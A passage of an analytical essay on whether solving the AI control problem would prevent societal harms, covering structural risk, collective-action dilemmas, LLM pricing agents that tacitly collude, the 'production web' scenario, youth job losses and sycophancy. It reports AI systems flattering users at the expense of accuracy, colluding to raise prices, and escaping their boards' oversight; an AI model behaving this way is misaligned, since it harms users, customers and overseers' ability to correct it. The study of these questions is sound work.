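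Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main AI example concerns nuclear weapons. Deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after a surprise attack, and states protect that ability partly by hiding weapons, for instance in submarines. AI might make the weapons easier to find, because it can collect and process far more data. A state that feared losing its weapons would feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. The war that followed might not involve AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is. But solving the control problem would not make it less plausible, because the rival state wants its AI to find the submarines, and control would make the search more dependable.

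Zwetsloot and Dafoe tell the perspectives apart by asking what would happen if a single agent behaved differently. Stopping the malicious user would prevent misuse, and a more careful engineer would prevent an accident. In a structural case, changing one agent's behavior would leave the risk about the same. They compare this kind of risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow. In the nuclear example, a calmer president in one country would not make the other country's submarines harder to find.

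A harm can fall into more than one of this test's three categories. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post based largely on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, recommends treating structure as a way of looking at any risk, because incentives contribute to accidents and misuse too. For example, a laboratory might publish a model to improve its reputation, and propagandists might then use it. On this view, one can ask how much incentives matter to a particular risk, but it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. Solving the control problem could also prevent some structural harms. If competition led developers to neglect control, the resulting harm would be both structural and a failure of control.

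### Who is to blame

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) says that most of the existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change, and that "accident" and "misuse" both misdescribe it. In his view, "accident" suggests that nobody could have seen the harm coming, which excuses people who should have foreseen it and in some cases did. "Misuse" suggests a villain, but Krueger says that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, while most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit.

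Rohin Shah replied in the comments that when a company's faulty product causes an "accident", people usually do blame the company. For example, people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. Shah thought "structural" was the word that suggested no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point but still thought "structural" often described reality better. He worried that "accident" leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives will push them to be less careful.

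Shah seems to be right about how people use the word, and Krueger about where to look for a remedy. They disagree less than it first appears, because a company can be at fault for giving in to a bad incentive. A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* offers a finer scale taken from the law. It runs from intended harm, through side effects that someone knows about, knowingly risks or should have foreseen, to harm that nobody could have been expected to foresee. Control would help most with the last kind, because a controlled system rarely surprises its principal. It would not help with a side effect that the principal knows about and accepts.

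War is a hard case for any such scale. Another commenter on Krueger's post, Steven Byrnes, imagines two countries that each tell an AGI to win a war, even if bystanders die, and together the two systems kill everyone. Byrnes would call this neither an accident nor misuse. Krueger answered that it would be odd to say the designers intended human extinction. That is true, but each side did intend its own part of the killing. Both systems could also have been certified under the narrower reading of the certificate in Chan's thought experiment.

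### Whose goals a system serves

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it takes into account everyone it affects. Solving the control problem would provide roughly direct alignment.

They give one example in two versions. Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network to keep users engaged, and it makes them more politically polarised. In the first version, Mark is dismayed. Direct alignment has failed, because the goal he gave the system was narrower than what he cared about. In the second, Mark finds out about the polarisation and carries on. The system is directly aligned with him, but social alignment has failed. The users are equally polarised in both versions, but control would have prevented the harm only in the first, where Mark did not want it.

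Externalities separate the two kinds of alignment. Korinek and Balwit say that a system creates an externality when it affects people without their agreement and without compensating them. Examples include unwanted surveillance and unfair screening of job applicants. Society would not want to remove every externality. A company that improves its product harms its competitors by taking their customers, but most societies permit this because consumers benefit. Social alignment requires the balance of benefits and harms that society would choose.

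It can be hard to say what society would choose. If society had a complete ranking of all the options, and built and ran the system itself, social alignment would be direct alignment with society as the principal. Korinek and Balwit regard this as an unreachable ideal. Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that, under some reasonable conditions, every method of combining individual rankings runs into this kind of problem unless one person dictates the result. Korinek and Balwit therefore propose a more modest standard: a system is socially aligned if none of its choices contradict what society generally agrees on. This standard does not settle questions on which people disagree, and larger groups tend to agree on less. It is still stricter than control, since a system that serves the second Mark may well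 violate it.

### One hundred obedient assistants

AI assistants that do exactly what their users want can still leave everyone worse off. Suppose 100 people each have such an assistant, and each assistant can take an action that benefits its user by 10 units but harms each of the other 99 people by 0.2 units. For instance, it might reserve appointments at every clinic in town in case its user falls ill, which makes everyone else wait slightly longer.

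If *k* of the other people act, a person ends up with 10 − 0.2*k* by acting and −0.2*k* by refraining, so acting is better by 10 whatever the others do.

| Number of others who act | Result of acting | Result of refraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | −10 |
| 99 | −9.8 | −19.8 |

So everyone acts, and each person ends with 10 − 19.8 = −9.8. If nobody had acted, each would have had 0.

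No assistant malfunctioned, and no principal intended harm. The assistants could have predicted the result and warned everyone, but anyone who was alone in heeding the warning would have gone from −9.8 to −19.8. The example meets Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for a structural risk because one person refraining reduces the combined loss by only 1 percent, from 980 to 970.2.

A large enough tax or penalty would change the result. A tax of more than 10 on each action would stop all of them. A tax of 19.8, the full cost to other people, would be better still, because it would not deter someone who stood to gain 25 and whose action would do more good than harm. Korinek and Balwit prefer taxes to bans for much the same reason when a total ban would be excessive, and add that governments can pass the revenue on to the people harmed. A rule against the action would also work if the expected penalty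 were more than 10. If the authorities caught one violation in four, the fine would have to exceed 40.

People could instead agree to refrain. Each would gain 9.8 if everyone did, but each could then gain another 10 by cheating, so someone has to enforce the agreement. Not everyone needs to join. Each member of a group of *m* gives up 10 and is spared 0.2(*m* − 1), so members benefit once there are at least 52 of them. But with exactly 52, each member would end at −9.6 and each outsider at 0.6, so everyone would rather be an outsider.

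People might also care about each other. Korinek and Balwit observe that a perfectly altruistic operator would solve the problem of social alignment. Less altruism would be enough in the example, where a person who gave other people's losses just over half the weight of their own would refrain. Developers could instead build this concern into the assistants, but such an assistant would sometimes go against a selfish principal's wishes.

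Control makes some of these remedies work better. Korinek and Balwit note that society can rely on rules for the operators of AI systems only if the operators comply and the systems do what the operators want. A tax on the owner of an uncontrolled assistant might not change what the assistant does. But control alone would not put such a tax in place. Whether controlled AI would do harm in this way also depends partly on how large its effects on other people are compared with what its users gain. If each action took 0.1 from the others instead of 0.2, everyone would still act, but each would end with a gain of 0.1.

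### Pricing algorithms that keep prices high

Sellers in a market have a similar problem. They all do well if they all charge high prices, but each can do better by undercutting the others. Here their failure to cooperate benefits the rest of society, because it keeps prices low. Pricing algorithms might learn to cooperate at customers' expense.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found that pricing programs could collude without anyone arranging it. The programs set prices repeatedly in a simulated market using Q-learning, a method of finding out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In the basic version of the market, two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. Customers tend to buy from the cheaper seller but may buy from the other, or buy nothing. The competitive price, at which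 neither seller could gain by changing its price alone, is about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

The programs could not communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a time before both gradually returned to high prices. The finding held when Calvano and colleagues changed the number of sellers or gave them unequal costs.

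Economists dispute whether such programs coordinate or just experiment too little to discover that a lower price would be more profitable. Q-learning is also not very practical, because it takes a long time to train and competitors can exploit it. Language models come already trained, and *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested them in the same market.

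Each of the two sellers had its own agent, which ran on GPT-4 and set a price in each of 300 periods. The agents saw the prices and their own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, and wrote notes for their next turn. Their instructions made the user's long-run profit the top priority and did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars. One version of the instructions repeated that the agents should not undermine profitability. The other added that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. The researchers ran each version 21 times, and both led to prices above the competitive level. Over the last 50 periods, prices averaged 1.69 with the version about undercutting. They were higher still with the version about profit, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge, and the sellers' profits came close to a monopolist's.

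The effect has persisted in newer models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues ran the profit version another 21 times with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, about 70 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and profits were a little over 40 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

The researchers also tested whether the agents' notes contributed to the high prices. GPT-4's notes sometimes included warnings against starting a price war, so the researchers reset earlier runs to a chosen period, replaced the notes with such a warning, and let the agent set its price again. Across 3,024 trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5 percent of the monopolist's markup. Replacing the notes with a recommendation to undercut lowered the price by nearly as much. These effects are small, and replacing the notes also erased everything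 else the agent had written. But the results suggest that the agents kept prices high partly because of what they had written about price wars.

Real competitors may well use models from different companies, which could make tacit cooperation harder. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in the market and tested 11 combinations of the cheapest models from four companies, running each combination 20 times for 200 periods. With four sellers, the incentive to undercut is strong. If all four charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20 per period, but a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34 and leaves the others with 0.08 each. Even so, four copies of Claude captured 79 percent of the extra profit available to a monopolist, four copies of Gemini captured 72 percent, and four copies of DeepSeek captured 24 percent. Four copies of GPT captured none because their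 prices drifted above the monopoly level. Mixing the models made no significant difference on average, although a market with one copy of each was less collusive than the average market in which all four sellers used the same model.

Whether control would prevent these harms depends on what the merchants want. Fish and colleagues describe merchants who don't intend to collude and whose AI assures them that it won't. If the AI keeps prices high anyway, it is acting against their wishes, and solving the control problem would fix that. Other merchants want as much profit as they can lawfully make. As Lee notes, competition law generally requires an agreement before it treats high prices as collusion, and these systems never make one. For these merchants, a system that keeps prices high works as intended. Better control would have lowered GPT's prices, but only to the monopoly price.

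*Institutional AI* (2026) tested two remedies for collusion on language models that chose how much to sell rather than what to charge. According to Lee, outside enforcement reduced collusion, but an instruction not to collude did not. Fully controlled models would presumably obey the instruction. But a seller who profits from high prices has little reason to give that instruction, so someone would still have to make sellers give it.

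These experiments took place in simple simulated markets, but Lee also cites field evidence from German petrol stations. Where two stations were each other's only local competitors, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Widespread overpricing would harm society, though far less than an existential catastrophe would.

### The production web

High prices at least benefit the sellers, but some harms may benefit nobody, and it may be unclear who caused them. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies the risks of AI by whose actions lead to them, whether those people act together, and whether they intend harm. The first category covers harms for which no one in particular is primarily responsible. Critch and Russell cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and cut the value of the US stock market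 by more than a trillion dollars within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage, but Critch and Russell warn that this may not always be possible as AI becomes more powerful and widespread.

They also tell a story about a program that predicts whether a person will be arrested in the next year. Employers use it to screen applicants, each wanting only to avoid hiring a thief. Together, their rejections leave innocent people who resemble past offenders without work, and some of them steal to live. The police use the same program to decide whom to investigate, and the resulting arrests seem to confirm its predictions.

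Their largest story is the "production web". Critch had already explored this kind of disaster in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, where humanity dies out although no single person or AI system is the cause. In the version by Critch and Russell, companies adopt AI assistants that recommend profitable decisions, and managers soon let the assistants make the decisions for them. Software and robots then become able to do almost any job. Companies that keep human staff cannot match their competitors' prices, so they automate or close. At first, life improves in almost every country.

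The automated companies prefer to trade with one another because they are all fast. In time, a group of them in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing no longer needs companies outside the group. They pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which their software learned by imitating business leaders. Even their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time the answer becomes clear, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot agree on when or how to shut them down. The companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

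The obvious objection is that a company whose AI really served its owners would not use up the air they breathe. This is a good objection to the story as told, because the story describes failures of control at many companies. The companies have goals that no person would endorse, and their boards can no longer understand or redirect them.

We can repair the story by giving every company a certificate like the one Onus had, so that each board can redirect its company whenever it likes. But each board knows that its company does only a small part of the damage, and that if it holds back, competitors will take its customers and do the damage instead. The boards are in the same position as the 100 people with their assistants. Still, the chance of preventing the damage is much better than in the original story, because governments can tax or forbid it, and companies that comply will have systems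 that comply too.

For the repaired story to end in catastrophe, governments would have to keep failing to act while the damage was plain to see. Companies might contribute to that failure. Critch and Russell point to the oil companies, which interfered with regulation in many places, and to the tobacco industry's similar record. Still, losing the air is a much stronger reason to act than most regulators have ever had. The production web therefore gives good support to the claim that controlled systems could together do serious harm, but much weaker support to the claim that they could end humanity, unless people also lose the influence needed to stop them.

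Critch and Russell argue that inspecting companies one at a time would not be enough to prevent this, because each company may be unaware of where their combined activity is leading. They want at least one institution to monitor the combined effects of the world's algorithms and check whether people can still shut them down or redirect them. Certifying each system separately would miss these combined effects. Critch and Russell also suggest that AI systems should take account of how many copies of them are running. For example, sending one person to Central Park for lunch may be good advice, but if a million copies of a program give that advice, the park will be unbearably crowded.

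### Developers who skip a control method that works

Competition can also lead people to disable a safety measure they already have. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car was involved in a fatal crash. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but as Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had deliberately turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

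A developer of highly capable AI could treat a control method in the same way. Suppose ten companies are racing to release such systems, and each one that skips the method has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. If all ten skip it, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.6 percent. If one company uses the method, the chance falls only to about 8.6 percent, and that company alone bears the delay. These figures are invented, but they show why a company might see little point in being careful alone, even if it cares about the danger.

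If the control problem counts as solved only once every developer uses the method, such a race doesn't count against the claim that solving it would be enough. Defenders of that claim can adopt this strict definition, but then they can't treat the discovery of a method as enough to prevent the harm.

If a control method took no extra time and did not reduce performance, companies would have little reason to skip it, and technical research would have removed most of the problem without regulation. Uber's engineers expected the brake to make their car look worse. They would have had much less reason to turn it off if it had almost never stopped the car needlessly. Research that reduces such drawbacks can therefore ease the competitive pressure to skip safety measures as well as make individual systems safer, which is a reason to concentrate on the control problem.

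Even if AI systems were easy to control, some races would continue, because people also compete over how to use systems that work. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the former US defence official Bob Work, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Control would reduce accidents with such weapons, but it would also make them more attractive to adopt. A crisis between two armies with perfectly obedient weapons could still move too fast for their leaders to think.

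Within a country, a legislature can impose safety rules on all competitors, so none of them loses by being careful. States have no such authority above them and must rely on agreements. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say such an agreement requires a shared definition of the problem, consensus on where the limits lie, technical means of checking compliance, and the political means to punish violations. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as evidence that rival states have kept such agreements before, at least for a while.

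## Measured harms to work, learning and judgement

AI systems that people already use may be taking jobs from young workers, weakening some people's skills and encouraging bad judgement in others. These harms are far smaller than a coup or a ruined atmosphere, so they bear only on the claim that control would prevent serious societal harm. They are useful evidence because researchers can study them in ordinary life.

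For each harm, we need to know whether AI caused it and whether it would still happen if every system had a certificate like Onus's, guaranteeing that it did what its principal intended. No system has such a certificate yet, so poor control may explain some of today's harm. For jobs, the hard question is whether AI is the cause.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and compared how employment in each group had changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

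They found no general loss of jobs. Employment in the whole sample grew by about 6 percent, and even the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4 percent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15 percent in the data for July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

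Employers seem to have caused the gap by hiring fewer young people, since young workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely to lose or leave their jobs. Base pay hardly changed with exposure, but the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

Employment growth also varied with how people used AI. Anthropic publishes data on the tasks people use its model Claude for, and classifies each use as doing the task for the person (automation) or helping the person do it. Where automation's share of use was one standard deviation higher, employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower, and the association weakened with age. A higher share of helping uses was not associated with slower growth, and among workers aged 41 to 49 it was associated with slightly faster growth.

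Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The following estimates from their paper show why. Each compares employment growth among 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed group of occupations with growth in the least exposed group, after adjusting for other differences between occupations.

| Differences allowed for | Gap in percentage points | Standard error |
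|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Allowing for education makes the most difference. Exposed jobs tend to employ graduates, and the pandemic disrupted young people's education, so employers might have turned away from recent graduates even without AI. Allowing for this roughly halves the gap, and what remains could plausibly be due to chance. But if AI mainly replaces knowledge learned from courses and textbooks, graduates are the people it would affect, and allowing for education would hide part of its effect.

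The pandemic complicates the comparison in another way. Exposed jobs boomed in 2020, and their position relative to the least exposed jobs improved by about 13 percentage points. It has since worsened by about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the boom. The other 17 are harder to explain as a correction, because the relative position had returned to its earlier level by late 2022 and then kept falling for more than three years.

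The payroll sample also has a higher share of large firms and exposed occupations than the country as a whole. From 2022 to 2024, it showed a gap of about 13 points between the most and least exposed groups, while a national census survey showed a gap of about 2 points, which could have been due to chance. Other government data are closer to the payroll records. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses records that link employers to employees. In the industries and states most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent over ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The decline is therefore probably not limited to ADP's clients, though industry is a much less precise measure of exposure than occupation.

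### The remote-work explanation

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) attribute much of the decline to remote work. Remote work makes new employees harder to supervise and slows their learning on the job, which gives firms a reason to prefer experienced workers. It is also most common in the jobs that AI could do. Across occupations, exposure to remote work and exposure to AI have a 0.77 correlation, so researchers who measured only AI exposure could easily mistake an effect of remote work for an effect of AI.

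To separate the effects of AI and remote work, Lambert and Schindler assembled records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they considered each alone, the share of new hires who were junior had fallen about 5 percentage points further by 2025 in occupations two standard deviations more exposed to AI, or to remote work. With both considered together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often too small to distinguish from zero.

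Lambert and Schindler also looked at firms and regions that had actually offered remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022, and found similar declines in junior hiring afterwards. They illustrate the size of the effect by comparing financial analysts, who have a lot of exposure to remote work, with carpenters, who have little. Relative to carpentry, about one in 20 new analyst jobs has gone to a senior person instead of a junior one.

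The timing partly supports them. According to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the junior share of new hires in the four countries was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. AI could hardly have caused that early decline.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. The Daily Upside's *Don't blame AI for youth unemployment as low-hire, low-fire job market continues* reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attribute 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) describes the economist Joshua Mask's finding that new workers earn less in occupations exposed to remote work than in other occupations, but that exposure to AI has no consistent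 negative effect.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have a reasonable reply. Allowing for remote work lowers their estimate only from about 18 points to 15. They also looked separately at jobs that are hard to do from home, including some that AI could do, such as bank teller and receptionist. Young people's employment in these jobs still grew more slowly where exposure to AI was higher. When they applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll records as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in young people's share of new hires.

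The disagreement therefore seems to come mostly from the data. Payrolls record who is employed, whereas Lambert and Schindler rely on online CVs and job adverts. But their data cover four countries and are much less tied to the clients of one company. Lambert and Schindler also do not rule out large effects of AI, and their data stop in 2025, while the payroll gap kept widening into mid-2026. Remote work may well have caused much of the early damage, with AI contributing more since then, but nobody has yet separated the two effects convincingly.

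### Graduate unemployment has not jumped

If AI were keeping graduates from finding any work, their unemployment rate should be rising. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise using data from the Current Population Survey, the main American household survey of employment. They studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education, and concentrated on June, July and August, when many of them are looking for a first job. Their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, so summer rates need to be compared with those of earlier summers.

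Unemployment among recent college graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026. TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) gives Fairlie and Wu's estimate of the rate as 7.3 percent, compared with 6.3 percent in 2022 and 7.8 percent in 2024. The rate also did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. When Fairlie and Wu included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking, the rate was nearly two points higher but still showed no significant increase.

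This conflicts with the payroll evidence less than it seems to. As TechSpot points out, a firm can hire fewer beginners in an exposed field without raising unemployment if the people it would have hired find work elsewhere or stop looking. In the payroll sample, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss, and total employment among 22–25-year-olds fell by only about 2 percent. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a shop counts as employed, and one who returns to university drops out of Fairlie and Wu's sample.

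The household survey is also much smaller than the payroll sample, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found it very noisy when they divided it by age and occupation. It is more useful for ruling out a large rise in unemployment than for detecting a moderate shift between kinds of job.

Other evidence points to losses in particular kinds of work, but not to mass unemployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, that found no clear relationship between AI and overall employment. But on one online marketplace for freelancers, writing jobs fell by 2 percent within four months of ChatGPT's release and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2 percent. Another study found that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 percent. AI has probably taken work from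 some people and created work for others.

### What control would do for an applicant

Irene Chang graduated from Georgia Tech in May 2026 with a degree in industrial and systems engineering. She told KERA News that she had sent about 450 applications and had about 19 interviews, but no offers (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job*, 2026). She thinks AI may be part of the reason. Suppose she is right, and a company that might have hired her as a data analyst uses an AI system instead.

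The company is the system's principal and wants good analysis at low cost, which a certified system would provide. The decision also affects Chang, but she is not the system's principal, so control does not protect her. Solving the control problem would not remove whatever part of the 19 percent gap AI caused, and a system that the company could trust completely might replace more people.

A defender of control can object that this is ordinary economic change. Machines have displaced workers for centuries, and few people think society should prevent every such loss. Customers may also gain from cheaper analysis. The objection has some force, and the losses measured so far are modest for young workers as a whole.

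But Chang does not receive the customers' gain unless someone arranges to share it with her. A legislature could do this with taxes and benefits, or pay for her to retrain. An employer could also use AI in ways that keep young people in work, since the payroll data link the decline to uses that do the task for the worker. Certifying a system would neither require nor prevent any of these choices. The harm is real but limited, and whether it becomes serious depends on how far displacement spreads and what people do about it.

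The dispute over remote work matters more for choosing a remedy. Lambert and Schindler see their result as good news, because firms could learn to supervise and train people better from a distance. They think the remedies would have to be more dramatic if AI were the main cause. A government that blamed the wrong cause might pay for retraining when better management would have been enough, or the reverse.

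### How people learn a job

A fall in junior hiring can also reduce the supply of experienced workers, because people acquire much of their skill in their first jobs. Lambert and Schindler explain this with a model of a firm that hires both juniors and seniors. A junior is partly an investment, since the firm hopes that they will become a senior. In slightly simplified notation, the value of a junior to the firm is

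*V*<sub>J</sub> = (*p* + *λV*<sub>S</sub>) / (*r* + *λ* + *δ*)

where *p* is what the junior produces now, less pay and the cost of supervision, *V*<sub>S</sub> is the value of a senior, *λ* is the rate at which juniors become seniors, *r* is the discount rate, and *δ* is the rate at which juniors leave.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a senior is worth 100, *r* is 0.05, *λ* is 0.2, *δ* is 0.15, and a junior at first just covers their own costs, so that *p* is 0. The junior is worth 20/0.4, or 50. Remote work could slow the junior's progress. If that lowered *λ* to 0.15, the junior would be worth about 43. Lambert and Schindler do not apply the model to AI, but AI could have a similar effect by doing the junior's routine work more cheaply. If that lowered *p* to −4, the junior would be worth 40. Either change gives the firm a reason to hire fewer juniors.

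The firm also undercounts the benefit of training. If no junior ever left, *δ* would be 0 and the same junior would originally have been worth 80. Juniors who leave take their skills with them, so much of the difference goes to other employers or to the juniors themselves. A firm that counts only its own share will train fewer people than would be best for everyone. If most firms cut back on juniors and plan to recruit seniors from one another, they could eventually run short of seniors.

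No firm in this scenario wants a shortage, and a firm's AI might even warn it that one is coming. But a firm that kept training people because of the warning could lose them to competitors, so the warning might change little. The firms are in a similar position to the 100 people with obedient assistants. Solving the control problem could therefore fail to prevent a loss of skill that every firm would prefer to avoid.

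Juniors could in principle pay for their training by accepting lower wages, which would raise *p* and make firms more willing to hire them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw little sign of this, since starting pay for young new hires had no obvious relationship with exposure to AI, but pay may take time to adjust. AI may also soon do the work of seniors, in which case a shortage of them would matter less to employers.

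Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest another reason to worry about first jobs. They distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from books and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice, mentors and experience of real situations. AI may be good at replacing codified knowledge and more likely to assist people who have tacit knowledge. Their evidence is suggestive at best, because the link between codified knowledge and weak hiring is no longer significant once they allow for education. But if they are right, older workers gained the knowledge that protects them from AI partly by doing the routine tasks that AI now does.

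AI can also help beginners. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes a large field study of customer support by Brynjolfsson and other colleagues. An AI assistant raised workers' productivity on average and helped novices and less skilled workers much more than experienced ones. The researchers thought the assistant was passing on the best workers' methods. In the model, this would raise *p* and make beginners more attractive to hire.

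Yet a tool that helps beginners who have a job does not necessarily help people looking for one, because a firm that gets more from each beginner may decide that it needs fewer of them. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* notes that the firm might instead keep the same team and do more work, and that only evidence can settle which happens. The early evidence from customer service is discouraging. Figures from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, show that employment of older workers in that field has been fairly stable or has grown, unlike that of the youngest.

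Higher productivity also does not show that the novices learned more. Someone who gives good answers with an assistant may have absorbed its advice or may just be passing it on. To find out which, a researcher would have to test how well the person works without the assistant. The difference matters mainly to people who may have to work alone, such as a nurse during a computer failure.

### Advice that leaves people worse off

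People also ask AI systems for advice about their own lives, and a system can harm them through sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for the potential to disempower users, using a method designed to protect their privacy. Sycophancy was one of the patterns it found.

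Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but the rate was substantially higher when people discussed personal matters such as relationships. Claude sometimes emphatically agreed with users who believed others were persecuting them or who had a grandiose view of themselves. At other times, it passed definite moral judgement on someone who was not in the conversation. It also wrote entire personal messages on matters of value, which users appeared to send word for word.

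A rate below one in a thousand can still involve many people. In this sample, it could mean up to 1,500 severe conversations, and a popular assistant may have far more conversations every day than the whole sample contains. But nearly all the conversations were not severe, so the study gives little reason to think that asking an AI for advice is usually dangerous.

The study's main weakness is that it measures the potential for harm rather than actual harm. A conversation can show that someone received a flattering answer, but usually not whether they then quarrelled with a friend or would have done so anyway. Someone they asked instead of the assistant might have flattered them too. All the conversations also came from one company's consumer product. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for disempowerment became more common over time, but this could reflect changes in what people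 use the assistant for as well as in the assistant itself.

Their most awkward finding for developers is that users gave higher ratings to the conversations with greater potential to disempower them. A developer that trained a model to earn high ratings could make the model more sycophantic without meaning to. The mistake would be hard to notice from the ratings, because they would go up.

### Whose wishes the system should serve

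Whether control would prevent sycophancy or the loss of skills depends on who the system's principal is and what counts as their intention. That intention could be what the user wants at that moment, what the user would want after thinking about the consequences, or what the company that provides the system wants. The table shows whether control would prevent each harm in each case.

| Harm | What the user wants now | What the user would want on reflection | What the provider wants |
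|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a job to AI | No, because the employer is the user | Only if the employer would rather keep the worker | No, if the provider sells the replacement |
| Loss of a skill | No, if the user wants a quick answer | Yes, if the user cares about learning | Only if the provider puts learning first |
| Sycophancy | No, if the user wants approval | Usually | Only if the provider prefers honesty to approval |

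Job loss is the case least open to interpretation, because the person harmed is not the principal on any reading. The other two harms fall on the user, and people often want something now that they would not want after more thought.

A student with an essay due in the morning might ask an assistant to write it. If the assistant writes the essay, it does exactly what the student wants at that moment, but the student learns very little. The student may have enrolled on the course to learn to write, in which case an assistant that served their considered wishes would have commented on a draft instead. If the school provided the assistant, the school might be the principal, the party whose wishes the assistant is meant to serve, and it would presumably want the same thing.

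Not every lost skill is a harm, though. Many people have forgotten how to do long division and would not want a calculator that made them practise it. They gave up the skill for something they valued more. A system that serves people's considered wishes has to distinguish the student from the calculator user, and the same person may be like the student in one subject and the calculator user in another.

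The assistant could find out what the student wants by asking beforehand. At the start of term, the student might tell it to give hints and never complete answers, but then tell it to ignore that instruction the night before the deadline. The student meant both instructions. An assistant that keeps to the earlier one may be protecting the student's education or obstructing an adult who has changed their mind for good reasons. The definition of intent alignment does not settle which instruction it should follow, so a developer has to decide.

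Sycophancy is easier for a defender of control to describe as a control failure. If someone asks whether they treated their sister unfairly, a flattering answer may be false. If they wanted the truth, the system has failed to give them what they wanted at the time. If they mainly wanted comfort, the system has provided it, but after more thought they would probably not choose to lose their sister for it. The defender can therefore say that a well-controlled assistant would be honest, and that today's sycophancy shows how far developers still are from solving the control problem.

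This is a good argument, and it probably applies to much of the harm that Sharma and colleagues describe. A person who believes that their neighbours are persecuting them does not benefit from an assistant that agrees, and would not thank it if they later realised they were wrong. But accepting the argument makes the control problem harder to solve, because the system has to estimate what a person would want if they were calmer and better informed, and sometimes act on that estimate when the person disagrees. The more a developer requires this of a system, the closer the task comes to value alignment, and the less the developer can claim to be merely making the system do as people say.

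Judged by the provider's wishes, a sycophantic assistant may or may not be a failure of control. If a company wants an honest assistant but trains it on users' ratings and gets a sycophantic one, control has failed, as it did with the boat in the racing game, and solving the control problem would fix it. But suppose the company learns about the sycophancy and keeps the assistant as it is, because users like it and renew their subscriptions. The assistant is then doing what the company intends, as Mark's recommendation system was once he knew about the polarisation and carried on.

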